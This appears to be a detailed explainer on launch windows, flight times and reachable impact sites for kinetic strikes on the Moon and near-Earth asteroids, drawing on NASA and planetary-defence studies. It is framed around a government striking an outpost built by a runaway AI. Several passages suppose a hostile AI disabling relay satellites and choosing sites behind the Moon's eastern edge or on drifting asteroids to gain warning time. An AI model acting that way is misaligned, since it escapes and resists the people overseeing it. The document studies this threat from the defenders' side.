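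NASA's newer Moon rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), works the same way. *Space Launch System Launch Window and Day of Launch Processes* (Craig and Ahmad, 2020) describes changing the azimuth as a way to track the Moon's apparent motion with little loss of performance. The loss is small because the Earth's rotation adds at most 0.41 km/s to a rocket launched from Florida, and launching at 72 degrees instead of due east reduces that by only about 0.02 km/s. Safety limits the azimuth from Florida more than performance does, because rockets must not drop debris on inhabited land.

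The gap between windows depends on the Moon's declination, its angle north or south of the Earth's equator. The Moon swings north and south every month, and its maximum declination varies between about 18 and 28.5 degrees over an 18.6-year cycle. A rocket launched due east enters an orbit tilted by the latitude of its launch site, and the tilt has to be at least as large as the Moon's declination on arrival. Florida's main launch site lies at 28.5 degrees north, so a due-east launch from there gives just enough tilt, even in years when the swing is largest. Sites nearer the equator have to launch north or south of due east for part of the month.

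Braud calculated the launch windows from Florida for azimuths between 70 and 110 degrees. When the Moon is over the equator, there are two windows a day of about five hours each, separated by gaps of six and eight hours. As the Moon's declination increases, the windows move closer together, and at 28.5 degrees they merge into one ten-hour window. The longest gap is then 14 hours, and Wheeler gives the same figure for Apollo. A second launch site at a different longitude would fill part of the gap.

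After launch, the rocket usually waits in a circular orbit until it reaches the burn point. Apollo crews needed at least an hour and a half in this orbit for checks. If they missed the first chance to burn, they could try again one orbit later, but the antipode would have moved out of their orbital plane, so the burn would need extra propellant to turn. An uncrewed strike could skip most of the checks and burn on its first orbit. With 14 hours of waiting and up to an hour and a half in orbit, a ready rocket could hit the near side of the Moon in less than three days with a departure burn of 3.22 km/s, or in less than two days with a burn of 3.67 km/s.

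If a rocket fails to launch on the first try, preparing it for another attempt may delay it longer than the Moon's motion does. Restarting an Apollo countdown that had stopped in its last six hours took between 24 and 40 hours, so planners wanted several launch days in a row. A 1960s study estimated the chance of launching at 85 to 90% with three days available and about 95% with five.

### Why Artemis rockets can't leave every day

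NASA could launch Artemis I, an uncrewed test flight in 2022, only during two weeks out of every four. In NASA's *Artemis I Mission Availability*, the period from 26 July to 10 August 2022 has 13 usable days, followed by almost two weeks with none. NASA lists four conditions that a launch day had to meet:

- The Moon had to be in the right part of its orbit for the rocket's upper stage to reach the planned path.
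- The Orion capsule could not spend more than 90 minutes at a time in darkness, because it ran on solar power.
- The return path had to suit a manoeuvre in which Orion dips into the atmosphere, skips out and comes back in.
- Orion had to splash down in daylight, so that crews could find it.

The last two rules don't apply to a strike, since nothing comes back. The darkness rule doesn't apply either if the spacecraft's batteries last two or three days. But these rules eliminated only some of the launch days, and the two-week gaps came mainly from the rocket. In *Inside Artemis 1's complex launch windows and constraints*, Artemis I mission manager Mike Sarafin ranked performance as the first constraint in an interview with Sloss.

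The upper stage of the first SLS version is too weak to push Orion to the Moon from a low circular orbit. The large first stage compensates by leaving Orion and the upper stage in an elliptical orbit, which for Artemis I ranged from 30 km to 1,806 km in altitude. The lowest point is inside the atmosphere, so they cannot stay in this orbit for long. The departure burn works best near that point, where the craft moves fastest, but the ascent from Florida largely fixes the point's location, which is wrong for a departure to the Moon for about half of each month.

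Merancy, Digiuseppe and Nelson (2022), in *Artemis Lunar Mission Availability & Design*, found that the lopsided orbit is the main limit on launch dates. It leaves between a few days and two weeks a month, depending on the payload and destination. A circular orbit has no low end to line up, and with the stronger upper stage that NASA designed to use one, a rocket can launch on almost any day. A strike planner whose rocket uses the lopsided orbit could get the same effect by carrying a lighter payload.

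Artemis II had even fewer chances to launch. In January 2026, NASA (2026) expected about one week of launch days followed by three weeks without any, because the rocket had to put the crew into a high orbit first and then line up with a free-return trajectory. The mission launched on the first of the five days listed for April.

Braud gives an older example of how a rocket's limits reduce the number of possible launch days. A rocket that could reach 10,780 m/s and had to make the trip in 66 hours could have launched from about 6 to 18 March 1969 and again from 3 to 12 April. On the days between, the Moon was too far away to reach in 66 hours at that speed. A strike mission could still have launched on those days with a longer flight, because reaching the Moon even at its farthest takes only about 10,760 m/s from the height that Braud assumed.

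Some Moon missions also have to meet another spacecraft. In *Enhancing Fast Transfer Launch Availability to the NRHO*, Benson, Asher and Reese (2025) looked for launch days for a cargo ship bound for a planned station that circles the Moon every six and a half days. For their example mission, with a short direct flight and 440 m/s for braking and other manoeuvres, they found at most two launch days in a row and five in total. Adding waiting loops near the Moon raised this to at least 20. A mission to an outpost on the ground doesn't have to fit such a timetable, because the Moon turns only about 13 degrees a day.

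Lighting is a harder constraint to avoid. Apollo pilots needed the Sun between 5 and 14 degrees above the horizon at the landing site to pick out craters and slopes. For about 60% of each month, no site in Apollo's target region met this requirement. A strike craft doesn't need those exact conditions, but it needs some light if it steers by an ordinary camera, and night lasts two weeks on most of the Moon. Near the south pole, where NASA plans to land, the Sun never rises more than about 6 degrees above the horizon, and long shadows cover much of the ground.

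A government that insisted on daylight might therefore have to wait up to two weeks, far longer than the 14 hours that the launch geometry requires. An infrared camera would probably avoid most of that wait, because running computers give off heat and stand out against the very cold ground at night. Radar is another option, as is steering by tracking alone, though that would be less accurate.

### Which parts of the Moon a strike can hit

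A fast craft comes almost straight from Earth and hits the side of the Moon that faces us. A slow one has little outward speed left, so the Moon runs into it and the craft hits the leading side. This is the left edge as seen from the northern hemisphere, at 90 degrees west on lunar maps. Braud computed flights of 60, 84, 167 and 350 hours, and in all of them the point of vertical impact lies on the leading half of the Moon.

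The craft can also hit places well away from that point, because it can aim to one side and the Moon's gravity pulls it in around the edge. The farthest place it can hit lies at an angle θ from the point of vertical impact, where

cos θ = −1 ÷ (1 + 2v² ÷ 2.38²)

Here v is the craft's speed relative to the Moon, in km/s, before the Moon's gravity noticeably affects it, and 2.38 km/s is the Moon's escape speed. A slower craft's path bends more, so it can hit points farther around the Moon.

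| Flight time | Vertical impact at | Reach along the Moon's equator | Share of the surface within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 days | 90° W | Everything except 53° E to 127° E | 90% |
| 2.1 days | 30° W | 151° W to 90° E | 75% |
| 27 hours | 13° W | 114° W to 87° E | 59% |
| 10 hours | 4° W | 96° W to 87° E | 51% |

These figures are estimates because they treat the Earth's gravity and the Moon's one after the other, but they agree well with the Apollo calculations. Wheeler reports that increasing the flight time from 50 to 110 hours moves the lowest point of a close pass across the far side, from 140 degrees west to 140 degrees east.

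A slower flight can reach the far side. The middle of it comes within reach at a flight time of about 70 hours, but the craft then arrives almost parallel to the ground, so a low hill or a crater rim could shield an outpost. After a five-day flight, the craft comes down at about 30 degrees above the horizon, which is much better for hitting something on the surface. These slower flights need slightly less delta-v than the two-day flight. A government that could hit the near side in a day would need three to five days to hit the middle of the far side.

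The hardest place to hit is a patch just behind the eastern edge, roughly between 91 and 127 degrees east. Neither the fast flights nor the five-day flight can reach it. Braud's flights of 167 and 350 hours can reach such places because they pass beyond the Moon's orbit, turn and hit the Moon on the way back. He concluded that ballistic impacts can cover the whole Moon if flight time is not limited. An AI that knew this might prefer to build in that patch for a few extra days of warning. A craft with a working engine could shorten the trip by braking as it passes the Moon and dropping onto the site, but braking would use some of the propellant that a plain impact saves.

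Hitting the Moon requires a precisely timed departure burn. For flights in the plane of the Moon's orbit, Braud found that moving the burn about 2 degrees around the Earth shifts the path from one edge of the Moon to the other. A craft in a 200 km orbit covers 2 degrees in half a minute. Slower flights also need larger course corrections than faster ones at the same stage of the trip.

The far side also has no direct radio link with Earth. Artemis II lost contact for a planned 40 minutes as it passed behind the Moon. A spacecraft sent to strike there would have to steer itself at the end or use a relay satellite, which a hostile AI nearby might try to disable. The Moon also wobbles slightly as seen from Earth, and according to Merancy and colleagues, this leaves some polar sites in view of Earth for only two to three weeks of each lunar month.

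### Why low-energy routes don't help

Some spacecraft save propellant by taking months to reach the Moon. They fly 1 to 1.5 million km from Earth, where the Sun's gravity changes their path so that they reach the Moon at low speed. South Korea's Danuri, which photographed the Falcon crater in August 2026, took this kind of route, as did the first lander of the Japanese company ispace, launched in December 2022. *Ballistic Lunar Transfer Design with Constraints on the Arrival Orbital Plane*, by Hernando-Ayuso, Gonzalez Meruelo and colleagues at ispace, describes the method and puts the saving at 100 to 150 m/s of delta-v compared with direct flights, which take about 2 to 5 days.

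All of that saving comes from the burn that puts the craft into orbit around the Moon. A craft meant to crash doesn't make this burn, so it saves nothing. It would also hit the Moon more slowly than on a direct route, and so do less damage. The departure burn is slightly larger too, because the craft has to climb well past the Moon. Reaching 1.5 million km from a 200 km orbit takes 3.20 km/s, while a direct route to the Moon takes at least 3.13 km/s. With the same 3.20 km/s, a craft aimed straight at the Moon would hit it in 55 hours.

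## How often do launch windows to an asteroid open?

Launch windows to main-belt asteroids open about every 14 to 18 months. For most near-Earth asteroids, the interval is less than three years, but for the few whose orbits closely match Earth's, it can be decades. These intervals are between the launches that need the least delta-v. A rocket with delta-v to spare can leave on many other dates, and for some asteroids it hardly has to wait.

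### How often Earth overtakes an asteroid

An asteroid in a larger orbit than Earth's takes longer to go around the Sun, so Earth keeps overtaking it. The synodic period is the time from one overtaking to the next. Suppose that Earth takes a time P₁ to go around the Sun and the asteroid takes P₂. Earth then turns through 360/P₁ degrees per day and the asteroid through 360/P₂, and Earth gains the difference. The two are back in the same relative position when Earth has gained a full lap of 360 degrees, which takes

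S = 360 ÷ |360/P₁ − 360/P₂| = 1 ÷ |1/P₁ − 1/P₂|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so the formula also works for asteroids inside Earth's orbit, which overtake Earth. Sergeyevsky and Snyder (1982) derive it the same way for launches to Jupiter in *Interplanetary Mission Design Handbook, Volume I, Part 3*. Earth moves 0.986 degrees a day and Ceres 0.214, so Earth gains 0.772 degrees a day and needs 466 days to gain a lap.

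The table treats every orbit as a circle in the same plane as Earth's. The delta-v figures are for Hohmann transfers from a 200 km orbit.

| Orbit size (AU) | Orbital period (years) | Synodic period | Delta-v to hit (km/s) | Delta-v to match speed (km/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1.03 | 34 years | 3.23 | 3.37 |
| 1.05 | 1.08 | 14 years | 3.23 | 3.59 |
| 1.2 | 1.31 | 4.2 years | 3.30 | 4.57 |
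| 1.5 | 1.84 | 2.2 years | 3.59 | 6.15 |
| 2.36 (Vesta) | 3.63 | 504 days | 4.53 | 8.96 |
| 2.77 (Ceres) | 4.61 | 466 days | 4.91 | 9.77 |

The synodic period gets shorter as the orbit gets larger, but it never falls below a year, because Earth would pass even a motionless target only once a year. It is 544 days at the inner edge of the main belt and 438 days at the outer edge.

### The cheapest asteroids can be the longest wait

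The asteroids at the top of the table need the least delta-v but have by far the longest synodic periods, both because their orbits are similar to Earth's. Drake calls this the synodic paradox in *Strategic Implications of Human Exploration of Near-Earth Asteroids*. The best target in that NASA study, 2000 SG344, is a few tens of metres across and has a synodic period of 29 years. In 2011 it was almost on the opposite side of the Sun from Earth, and the next good launch dates for a crewed trip were 16 years away.

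Few known asteroids are this extreme. *The Need for Speed in Near-Earth Asteroid Characterization* (Galache, Beeson and colleagues, 2015) calculated synodic periods for the 9,723 near-Earth asteroids known in March 2013. Almost 80% were under three years, and only 5% were over ten. *Direct low-energy trajectories to Near-Earth Objects* (2024) searched 32,396 near-Earth asteroids and comets and found 72 whose orbits stay between 0.9 and 1.1 AU and tilt by no more than 5 degrees.

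Many more of these asteroids probably exist, because the slow drift that delays a launch also keeps them too far away for telescopes to find easily. *Geometric characterization of the Arjuna orbital domain* (2014) describes a group of them, less than 50 m across, as intrinsically hard to discover for this reason. *Prospects for Future Human Space Flight Missions to Near-Earth Asteroids* (Barbee, Abell and colleagues, 2023) reports that astronomers have usually found low-delta-v asteroids only when a launch opportunity was imminent. An AI could settle on one just after Earth had passed it and then drift away from Earth for years. It would have little to build with, though, because a 50 m asteroid holds only roughly 160,000 tonnes of rock.

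The slow drift helps an attacker in one way, by keeping each window open for a long time. Drake counted launch dates between 2025 and 2035 for a crewed round trip of up to a year, launched on three heavy rockets. The asteroid 2000 SG344 had 1,320 days of open window, while 2003 LN6, which has a synodic period of four years, had 56. A one-way strike needs less delta-v than a round trip, so its windows to both asteroids should be longer.

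Some asteroids with Earth-like orbits do not drift away from Earth. 2016 HO3 is 50 to 100 m wide and, as Aerospace America reported, will stay close to Earth for at least a century.

### Where the target must be at launch

The phase angle is the angle, measured at the Sun, by which the target is ahead of Earth. On a Hohmann transfer to Ceres, the craft travels 180 degrees while Ceres travels 101, so Ceres must be 79 degrees ahead at launch. The required angle is 72 degrees for Vesta, 44 for Mars and only 6 for the asteroid at 1.05 AU.

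A faster craft leaving in the same direction, straight along Earth's path, must leave at about the same time. With a C3 of 100 instead of 40, it crosses Ceres's orbit after only 117 degrees, and Ceres moves only 44.5 degrees during the shorter flight. The required phase angle is 72.5 degrees, almost the same as before, because both angles shrink by nearly the same amount.

The best date for the fast flight comes about eight days after the best date for the slow one, because Earth takes that long to close the remaining 6.5 degrees. The fast flight saves almost nine months of travel, but a government that just missed both dates would still have to wait more than a year to use either route again.

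### Why elongated and tilted orbits break the rule

The synodic period predicts launch dates well when both orbits are nearly circular and lie in nearly the same plane. Many near-Earth asteroids have elongated, tilted orbits. 2024 YR4 takes almost exactly four years to travel from 0.85 AU out to 4.18 AU and back, which gives it a synodic period of 16 months. But Hibberd and Eubanks found that low-delta-v launches for a flyby recur every four years. Earth and the asteroid align three times in those four years, but the asteroid is near Earth's orbit at only one of these alignments and far out towards Jupiter at the other two.

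Launch windows to asteroid 2000 FJ10 are more irregular. *Physical and dynamical characterisation of low Delta-V NEA (190491) 2000 FJ10* (2012) found windows about three years apart, but the favourable ones this century fall in two groups, from 2000 to 2012 and from 2047 to 2059, with a 35-year gap between them. Seen from Earth, the asteroid traces a looping pattern that repeats almost exactly every three years, and each window is good while one of the loops lies close to Earth. The pattern slowly turns, however, and after about 15 years no loop comes near.

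Even launch windows to the planets don't repeat exactly. Sergeyevsky and Snyder note that some years are better than others for launches to Jupiter because planetary orbits are slightly elongated and tilted.

A tilted orbit restricts launch windows in a different way, because the asteroid crosses the plane of Earth's orbit at only two points, called nodes. Hitting it at a node takes the least delta-v, since the craft can stay in Earth's plane. *Mission Design of DESTINY+* (2022) gives an example. The Japanese probe was to fly past Phaethon, whose orbit is steeply tilted and very elongated. The flyby had to happen at a node and close enough to Earth for the probe to communicate, and only January 2028 and November 2030 met both conditions. Those dates are about two of Phaethon's 1.43-year orbits apart, which is less than its synodic period of 3.3 years.

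If the craft meets the asteroid away from a node, its path has to lie in a plane that contains the Sun, Earth's position at launch and the asteroid's position on arrival. The tilt of that plane follows from

sin(tilt of the path) = sin(target's angle above Earth's plane) ÷ sin(angle travelled around the Sun)

Suppose the target is 5 degrees above Earth's orbital plane. If the craft travels 120 degrees around the Sun, its path has to tilt by 5.8 degrees. At 170 degrees the tilt is 30 degrees, and at 175 degrees the path has to go over the Sun's poles. Earth moves only within its orbital plane, so the rocket has to supply all the speed perpendicular to it. A 30-degree tilt requires an excess speed of at least 15 km/s.

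A Hohmann transfer, which travels exactly 180 degrees, therefore doesn't work for an asteroid on a tilted orbit unless the craft arrives at a node. Planners can choose a somewhat shorter or longer arc, or add a burn partway to change the path's tilt. Ceres's orbit is tilted by almost 11 degrees, so the 79-degree figure gives only a first estimate of the launch date.

### Lambert's problem and the porkchop plot

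Planners find actual launch windows by computing thousands or millions of possible flights and looking for those that need little delta-v. Each computation solves Lambert's problem, which is to find the orbit around the Sun that connects a starting point to an end point in a given time.

Johann Lambert, an 18th-century mathematician, found that the flight time depends on only three lengths. *Analysis of the porkchop plot considering eccentric and inclined planetary orbits* (Fossen, 2022) gives these as the sum of the launch and arrival points' distances from the Sun, the straight-line distance between those points, and half the long axis of the spacecraft's orbit. The launch and arrival dates fix the first two lengths, because astronomers know where Earth and the asteroid will be. A computer then adjusts the third until the flight time matches the number of days between those dates.

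A flight of less than one lap around the Sun has two solutions, one going the short way around and the other the long way. One of them travels against the motion of the planets, and planners almost always discard it because the craft would first have to cancel Earth's orbital speed of 29.8 km/s. Subtracting Earth's velocity from the craft's at launch gives the excess speed, and subtracting the asteroid's velocity from the craft's on arrival gives the closing speed.

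The method includes only the Sun's gravity. Sergeyevsky and Snyder put the resulting error at less than a day of flight time even for small planets such as Mars.

A porkchop plot shows the results for a grid of dates. The horizontal axis gives the launch date, and the vertical axis gives the arrival date or the flight time. Contour lines join flights with the same C3, as lines on a map join places of the same height. The name comes from the shape of the contours around a good launch date. Plots for Mars often have two areas of low C3, one for paths of less than 180 degrees and one for longer paths. A ridge of higher C3 separates them, where the tilt of the path becomes extreme. NASA's *Interplanetary Mission Design Handbook* contains porkchop plots for every Mars opportunity from 2026 to 2045.

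To read a porkchop plot, a planner finds the contour for the highest C3 at which the rocket can carry the payload. Every point inside it is a possible flight, and its left and right edges are the first and last launch dates. The flight at the centre needs the least launch energy, but a government that wanted to strike quickly would look for the earliest arrival date inside the contour.

Hibberd and Eubanks's plot for 2024 YR4 shows flight time against launch date, with colour for the excess speed. Two dark blue areas four years apart, in 2028 and 2032, mark launches that need only a fraction of a km/s. Each area covers most of a year of launch dates, and the best flights mostly last less than a year. Each also contains two darker bands. Flights in one band reach the asteroid in October, when it comes in to Earth's distance from the Sun but is still well above Earth's orbital plane. Flights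 in the other arrive in late December, when it crosses that distance again on its way out and is almost in the plane. The bands slope downwards because, for a given arrival date, launching a day later shortens the flight by a day.

A search for the lowest C3 can miss other useful flights. Hibberd and Eubanks's software at first returned December arrivals for most launch dates. It found the well-lit routes with a C3 of about 8, which reach the asteroid in September, only after they ruled out arrivals after October. A planner whose priority was an early hit would have to set the software to search for one. The same kind of grid can also show what a strike would achieve. In their study of 2024 YR4, Barbee and colleagues plotted, for each launch date and flight time, the largest asteroid that an impactor could break up.

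Fossen changed the elongation, tilt and orientation of the target's orbit, mostly one at a time, to see how each moved and reshaped the low-delta-v areas on the plot. For asteroids with unusual orbits, a planner can use the results to skip dates that can't work. Solving Lambert's problem over a long span of dates takes a lot of computing, which matters more for surveys of many targets than for a strike on one. NASA teams had computed 79 million round trips to more than 7,600 asteroids by 2011, according to Drake.

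### What spare launch energy buys

No real mission relies on leaving at the moment of lowest delta-v. Drake points out that planners need a margin for an underperforming engine, navigation errors and delays on the ground. A rocket with extra delta-v can leave early and aim slightly inwards to travel a longer arc around the Sun, or leave late and aim outwards for a shorter one.

The extra times below are for Ceres, with its orbit treated as circular and untilted. They include only flights that take no longer than the Hohmann transfer.

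| Highest C3 (km²/s²) | Delta-v (km/s) | Length of the window | Longest wait for the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.9 | A moment | 466 days |
| 50 | 5.3 | About 6 weeks | About 425 days |
| 100 | 7.1 | About 14 weeks | About 370 days |

An extra 0.4 km/s of delta-v extends the launch window by six weeks, but a further 1.8 km/s adds only another eight. Accepting longer flights would extend the window further, but a craft that leaves late and flies slowly may not arrive much sooner than one that waits for the next window.

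Extra energy helps far more when the asteroid's orbit is like Earth's. When the asteroid at 1.05 AU is on the far side of the Sun, the next low-energy launch is almost seven years away. A craft can leave then anyway, in the direction of Earth's motion, with an excess speed of about 3.8 km/s, which puts it into an orbit lasting 1.6 years. About a year and a half after launch, as it falls back towards Earth's distance from the Sun, it hits the asteroid at about 5 km/s. The departure burn is 3.9 km/s instead of 3.2. With a burn of up to 4.5 km/s, a craft can launch on any date and reach the asteroid this way within about two years.

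So the synodic paradox is much less of an obstacle to a strike than to a crewed mission. Drake found that more powerful rockets lengthen the windows only up to a point, but that was for crews who had to stop at the asteroid, leave it again and get home within a year. The one-year limit rules out such long loops.

Extra launch energy can also open a second window. Barbee and colleagues studied sending Janus, a pair of small NASA spacecraft that were built but never launched, past 2024 YR4. The craft can't operate more than 1.62 AU from the Sun, so they have to reach the asteroid within that distance. With a C3 of 42 to 52, they could leave during about two weeks in June 2028. A rocket that can reach a C3 above 94 could also launch them in the first week of December, after the asteroid has passed its closest point to the Sun. The craft would follow it outwards and reach it in 70 to 86 days.

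A craft on the December route would reach the asteroid at less than 2 km/s, compared with about 10 km/s for the June flights. An impactor would therefore carry only about a thirtieth as much energy per kilogram, so this window suits a visit better than a kinetic strike. On some dates, even the largest rockets aren't powerful enough for the trip. A craft ready when astronomers discovered 2024 YR4 would have had to wait about 11 months to launch.

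### Which directions a launch site can serve

Even on a good date, the craft has to leave Earth in the right direction. As with the Moon, the tilt of its orbit around the Earth has to be at least as large as the declination of that direction, unless the craft uses propellant to change the plane of its orbit.

The launch site's latitude and the launch azimuth set the tilt:

cos(tilt) = cos(latitude) × sin(azimuth)

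Launches from Florida reach orbits tilted from 28.5 degrees to the equator, for a due-east launch, to about 33 degrees, at the edges of the azimuth range used for Apollo. Any of these orbits allows a departure straight along Earth's path around the Sun, because Earth's axial tilt keeps that direction within 23.4 degrees of the equator.

Asteroids with tilted orbits can require much steeper departures. A flight that needs 3 km/s of excess speed forwards and 3 km/s northwards out of Earth's orbital plane leaves at 45 degrees above that plane. Its declination is between about 22 and 68 degrees, depending on the time of year, and Florida's usual launch azimuths don't work for much of that range. The craft could turn during its departure burn, but at a C3 of 10, turning by 10 degrees adds about 0.35 km/s of delta-v. A site that can launch safely towards the north or south avoids the extra delta-v,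 although the rocket gets less help from Earth's rotation. The two Janus flights that Barbee and colleagues give as examples leave at declinations of about 4 degrees south and 6 degrees north, well within Florida's range.

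## How long would it take to hit a near-Earth asteroid?

A flight to a near-Earth asteroid can last less than three weeks or more than two years, depending mainly on where the asteroid is when the rocket is ready. Most of the flights that planetary-defence planners have calculated take between four months and two and a half years, and waiting for a launch date can add as much as three years. A government with a rocket ready can therefore expect a hit roughly one to three years after it orders the mission. DART, whose target was passing fairly close to Earth at the time, launched in November 2021 and hit ten months later.

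### Chasing an asteroid that has just gone by

Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, just after it had passed Earth. Barbee and colleagues calculated how soon a spacecraft that was ready to launch could have reached it, using coasting flights with launch dates from 1 January 2025 onwards. The earliest arrivals came from launches in December 2025, about 11 months after the discovery. Those flights would have reached the asteroid between January and March 2027, just over two years after astronomers found it.

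The speeds explain most of the delay. The asteroid passed Earth at about 13 km/s. A Falcon Heavy's most energetic launch has a C3 of about 100 km²/s², which leaves an excess speed of 10 km/s, so a craft sent straight after the asteroid could not have caught it. The craft had to meet the asteroid near the far end of its orbit, more than 4 AU from the Sun, where it moves slowly. Earth also had to travel most of the way around the Sun to reach the right launch position. A craft that leaves along Earth's path with a C3 of 100 km²/s² would, by the energy equation, take about 380 days to get that far out, which agrees with the study, and would hit at roughly 13 km/s.

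Planners usually take "rapid response" to mean a launch within a few months of discovery and an arrival within a few months of launch. 2024 YR4 allowed neither, and Barbee and colleagues conclude that only launches with a C3 above 100 km²/s² could have reached it that quickly. Reaching it on its way out would have required a C3 of more than about 175 km²/s², which means at least 9.4 km/s of delta-v from a 200 km orbit.

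Later flights to the same asteroid differ greatly from one another. The delta-v figures in this table are for departure from a 200 km orbit.

| Launch | Flight time (days) | Arrival | C3 (km²/s²) | Delta-v (km/s) | Closing speed (km/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 2028 | 136 | 17 October 2028 | 45.5 | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| 8 December 2028 | 72 | 18 February 2029 | 99 | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| 8 April 2030 | 858 | 13 August 2032 | 26 | 4.4 | 24.7 |
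| 16 January 2031 | 350 | 1 January 2032 | 61 | 5.7 | 16.5 |
| 9 April 2032 | 146 | 2 September 2032 | 12 | 3.8 | 21.2 |

The launch date is a poor guide to when a craft will hit the asteroid. The craft on the longest of these flights leaves in April 2030 and goes around the Sun more than once before impact. It leaves two years before the April 2032 craft but arrives only 20 days earlier. The January 2031 craft leaves nine months after the April 2030 craft but arrives seven months before it, because it has more launch energy and takes a more direct route.

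Barbee and colleagues picked the last three of these flights to break up the largest possible asteroid, and didn't choose any of the flights for an early hit. The two flights in 2028 are for the Janus spacecraft, whose limits on distance from the Sun and Earth rule out many other dates. Hibberd and Eubanks found that, without those limits, low-energy launches are possible through most of 2028.

The lowest-energy launch is in late March 2028, and the craft arrives about nine months later, in late December. Later launches arrive on almost the same date, so a craft that leaves in late September flies for only about three months. With the high launch energy in the table, a craft that leaves in early June can arrive in mid-October. That is about ten weeks sooner than with a low-energy launch in the same month, but it takes 1.9 km/s more delta-v. For a craft with a hydrogen engine that starts at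 100 tonnes in low Earth orbit, the extra delta-v would reduce the mass that arrives from 48 tonnes to 31.

Leaving slightly earlier, from March through May, would be a better way to save time, because the craft could then take one of the well-lit routes that arrive in September.

If a government gave the order just after the December 2028 window closed, the craft could still reach the asteroid in 2031 by leaving by late 2029, according to Barbee and colleagues. This flight would repeat the 2025 chase because the asteroid's orbit takes almost exactly four years. A strike on this asteroid with a rocket ready to launch would therefore take two or three months at best and about two years at worst.

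Stopping at the asteroid narrows the choice of dates much more than it lengthens the flight. Barbee and colleagues looked for rendezvous missions that use ordinary chemical engines and deliver at least two tonnes. All six examples leave between 28 October and 14 November 2028, with flights lasting from six months to almost three years.

These missions are not needed to protect the Moon. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) report in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* that the James Webb Space Telescope photographed the asteroid twice in February 2026. The new orbit takes it within about 22,900 km of the Moon's centre in December 2032. This orbit differs very little from the old one, so the flight times above still hold.

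An attacker might not know exactly where the target is. Telescopes on the ground lost sight of 2024 YR4 in March 2025 and can't see it again until 2028. During that gap, the space telescope reduced the uncertainty in the asteroid's predicted path past Earth in 2032 from about 23,000 km to about 700 km. A government waiting for a launch window to a small asteroid might need a telescope that good to track it.

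### The flights in NASA's 2024 exercise

In April 2024, officials and scientists practised their response to an imaginary asteroid with a 72% chance of hitting Earth on 12 July 2038. It was somewhere between 60 and 800 m wide. *Space Mission Options*, from NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS), describes the flights that mission designers offered them.

| Type of flight | Launch | Arrival | Flight time (months) |
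|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | August 2024 | January 2026 | 17 |
| Intercept | November 2025 | July 2027 | 20 |
| Intercept | September 2027 | July 2028 | 10 |
| Intercept | May 2029 | January 2031 | 20 |
| Intercept | July 2032 | July 2033 | 12 |
| Intercept | August 2034 | January 2036 | 17 |
| Rendezvous | June 2026 | May 2028 | 23 |
| Rendezvous | July 2028 | December 2030 | 29 |
| Rendezvous | July 2029 | December 2032 | 41 |
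| Rendezvous | July 2033 | December 2035 | 29 |

The designers planned the intercepts mainly as flybys to photograph the asteroid, but the same path would also work for a collision. The last four also appear in their list of impact missions. The rendezvous flights are slow partly because they assume a craft like NASA's Psyche, whose electric engines use little propellant but produce so little thrust that they have to run for months.

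Five of the six intercepts arrive at intervals of two and a half years, which is how often the asteroid returns to where its orbit crosses Earth's. The designers say all their viable missions meet it near there. The craft that arrives in July 2027 doesn't fit this pattern and has the highest cost rating of the six.

Flight times alone understate how long a strike would take, because the intercept launch dates are 15 to 38 months apart. A government ready in September 2027 could hit the asteroid in ten months, but one that became ready just after the May 2029 launch date would have to wait until July 2032, and its craft would arrive 50 months after the order. For an order given at a random date between August 2024 and August 2034, the average time to a hit is about 28 months, of which the flight takes a little over half.

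These are upper estimates. CNEOS says that many other flybys are available for other arrival dates, but the designers left some out because they were giving officials a short list to discuss, with prices and construction times. A planner who cared only about speed would search all the dates and would probably find a flyby in the three-year gap before July 2032, at a higher launch energy.

Planners don't always have this much time. *Space Mission Options for the 2021 PDC Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Scenario* (Barbee, Benson and colleagues, 2021) covers an imaginary asteroid found only six months before it was due to hit Earth. Every flight in the 2024 list takes longer than six months.

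### What it takes to reach nine asteroids in ten

The time needed to hit an asteroid depends so much on its orbit that one or two examples can mislead. The study by Chabot and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory covers 2,340 potentially hazardous asteroids, meaning that their orbits come within 0.05 AU (7.5 million km) of Earth's and they are probably at least 140 m wide.

The team looked for limits within which one spacecraft design could fly past more than 90% of these asteroids. It settled on a flight time of up to 2.5 years, a C3 of up to 30 and a closing speed of up to 25 km/s. The craft must also work anywhere between 0.9 and 2.0 AU from the Sun. Reaching a C3 of 30 from a 200 km orbit takes 4.5 km/s of delta-v, less than a Hohmann transfer to Ceres.

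These are outer limits, so 2.5 years is not a typical flight time. One asteroid might require a long flight but little launch energy, and another a short flight that ends at high speed, so the spacecraft has to be able to handle both. Chabot and colleagues say a single encounter is unlikely to reach all the limits at once. The April 2032 flight to 2024 YR4, for example, comes fairly near the limit for closing speed but takes less than five months and has a C3 of only 12.

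Chabot and colleagues point out that they could have chosen a shorter maximum flight time by allowing higher values for the other limits. They considered only flights that coast all the way after leaving Earth, without gravity assists from other planets. A government that could launch at a C3 of 60 or 100 should be able to reach many of the same asteroids sooner, but would deliver less mass.

The flight time doesn't include any wait before launch. Shifting every asteroid to pass close to Earth in the early 2030s was a sensible way to imitate a threat, since an asteroid that will hit Earth has to approach it. But because of that shift, a government planning to strike a real asteroid can't assume that it will be able to launch within 2.5 years or that the flight will be as easy.

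### An outpost's asteroid may be nowhere near

All three studies concern asteroids that will pass close to Earth around a known date. An asteroid with an AI's outpost on it might not do so for decades. If an order to strike 2024 YR4 came at a random moment, the asteroid would most likely be out of reach. It spends only about a fifth of its time within 2 AU of the Sun, or about ten months in every four years. For the other three years it is farther out than any craft within the Johns Hopkins limits could go.

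Many near-Earth asteroids never come close to Earth. Eros stays roughly 0.15 AU outside Earth's orbit even at its nearest point. It is about 17 km wide on average, so it holds far more material than 2024 YR4. Eros is outside the set of asteroids that Chabot and colleagues studied, so their study does not cover an outpost there.

A rough estimate for an asteroid of this kind can assume a circular orbit at 1.5 AU, about the size of Eros's, in the same plane as Earth's. A Hohmann transfer takes 255 days. With a C3 of 30, a craft that leaves in the same direction arrives in 116 days and hits at about 10 km/s. The synodic period is 26 months, so a government that had just missed the launch date and waited for the same flight would hit the asteroid about 30 months after the order. Other routes, such as longer arcs around the Sun, would allow launches during part of that wait. Eros's actual orbit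 is tilted and slightly elongated, so some windows would be worse than others.

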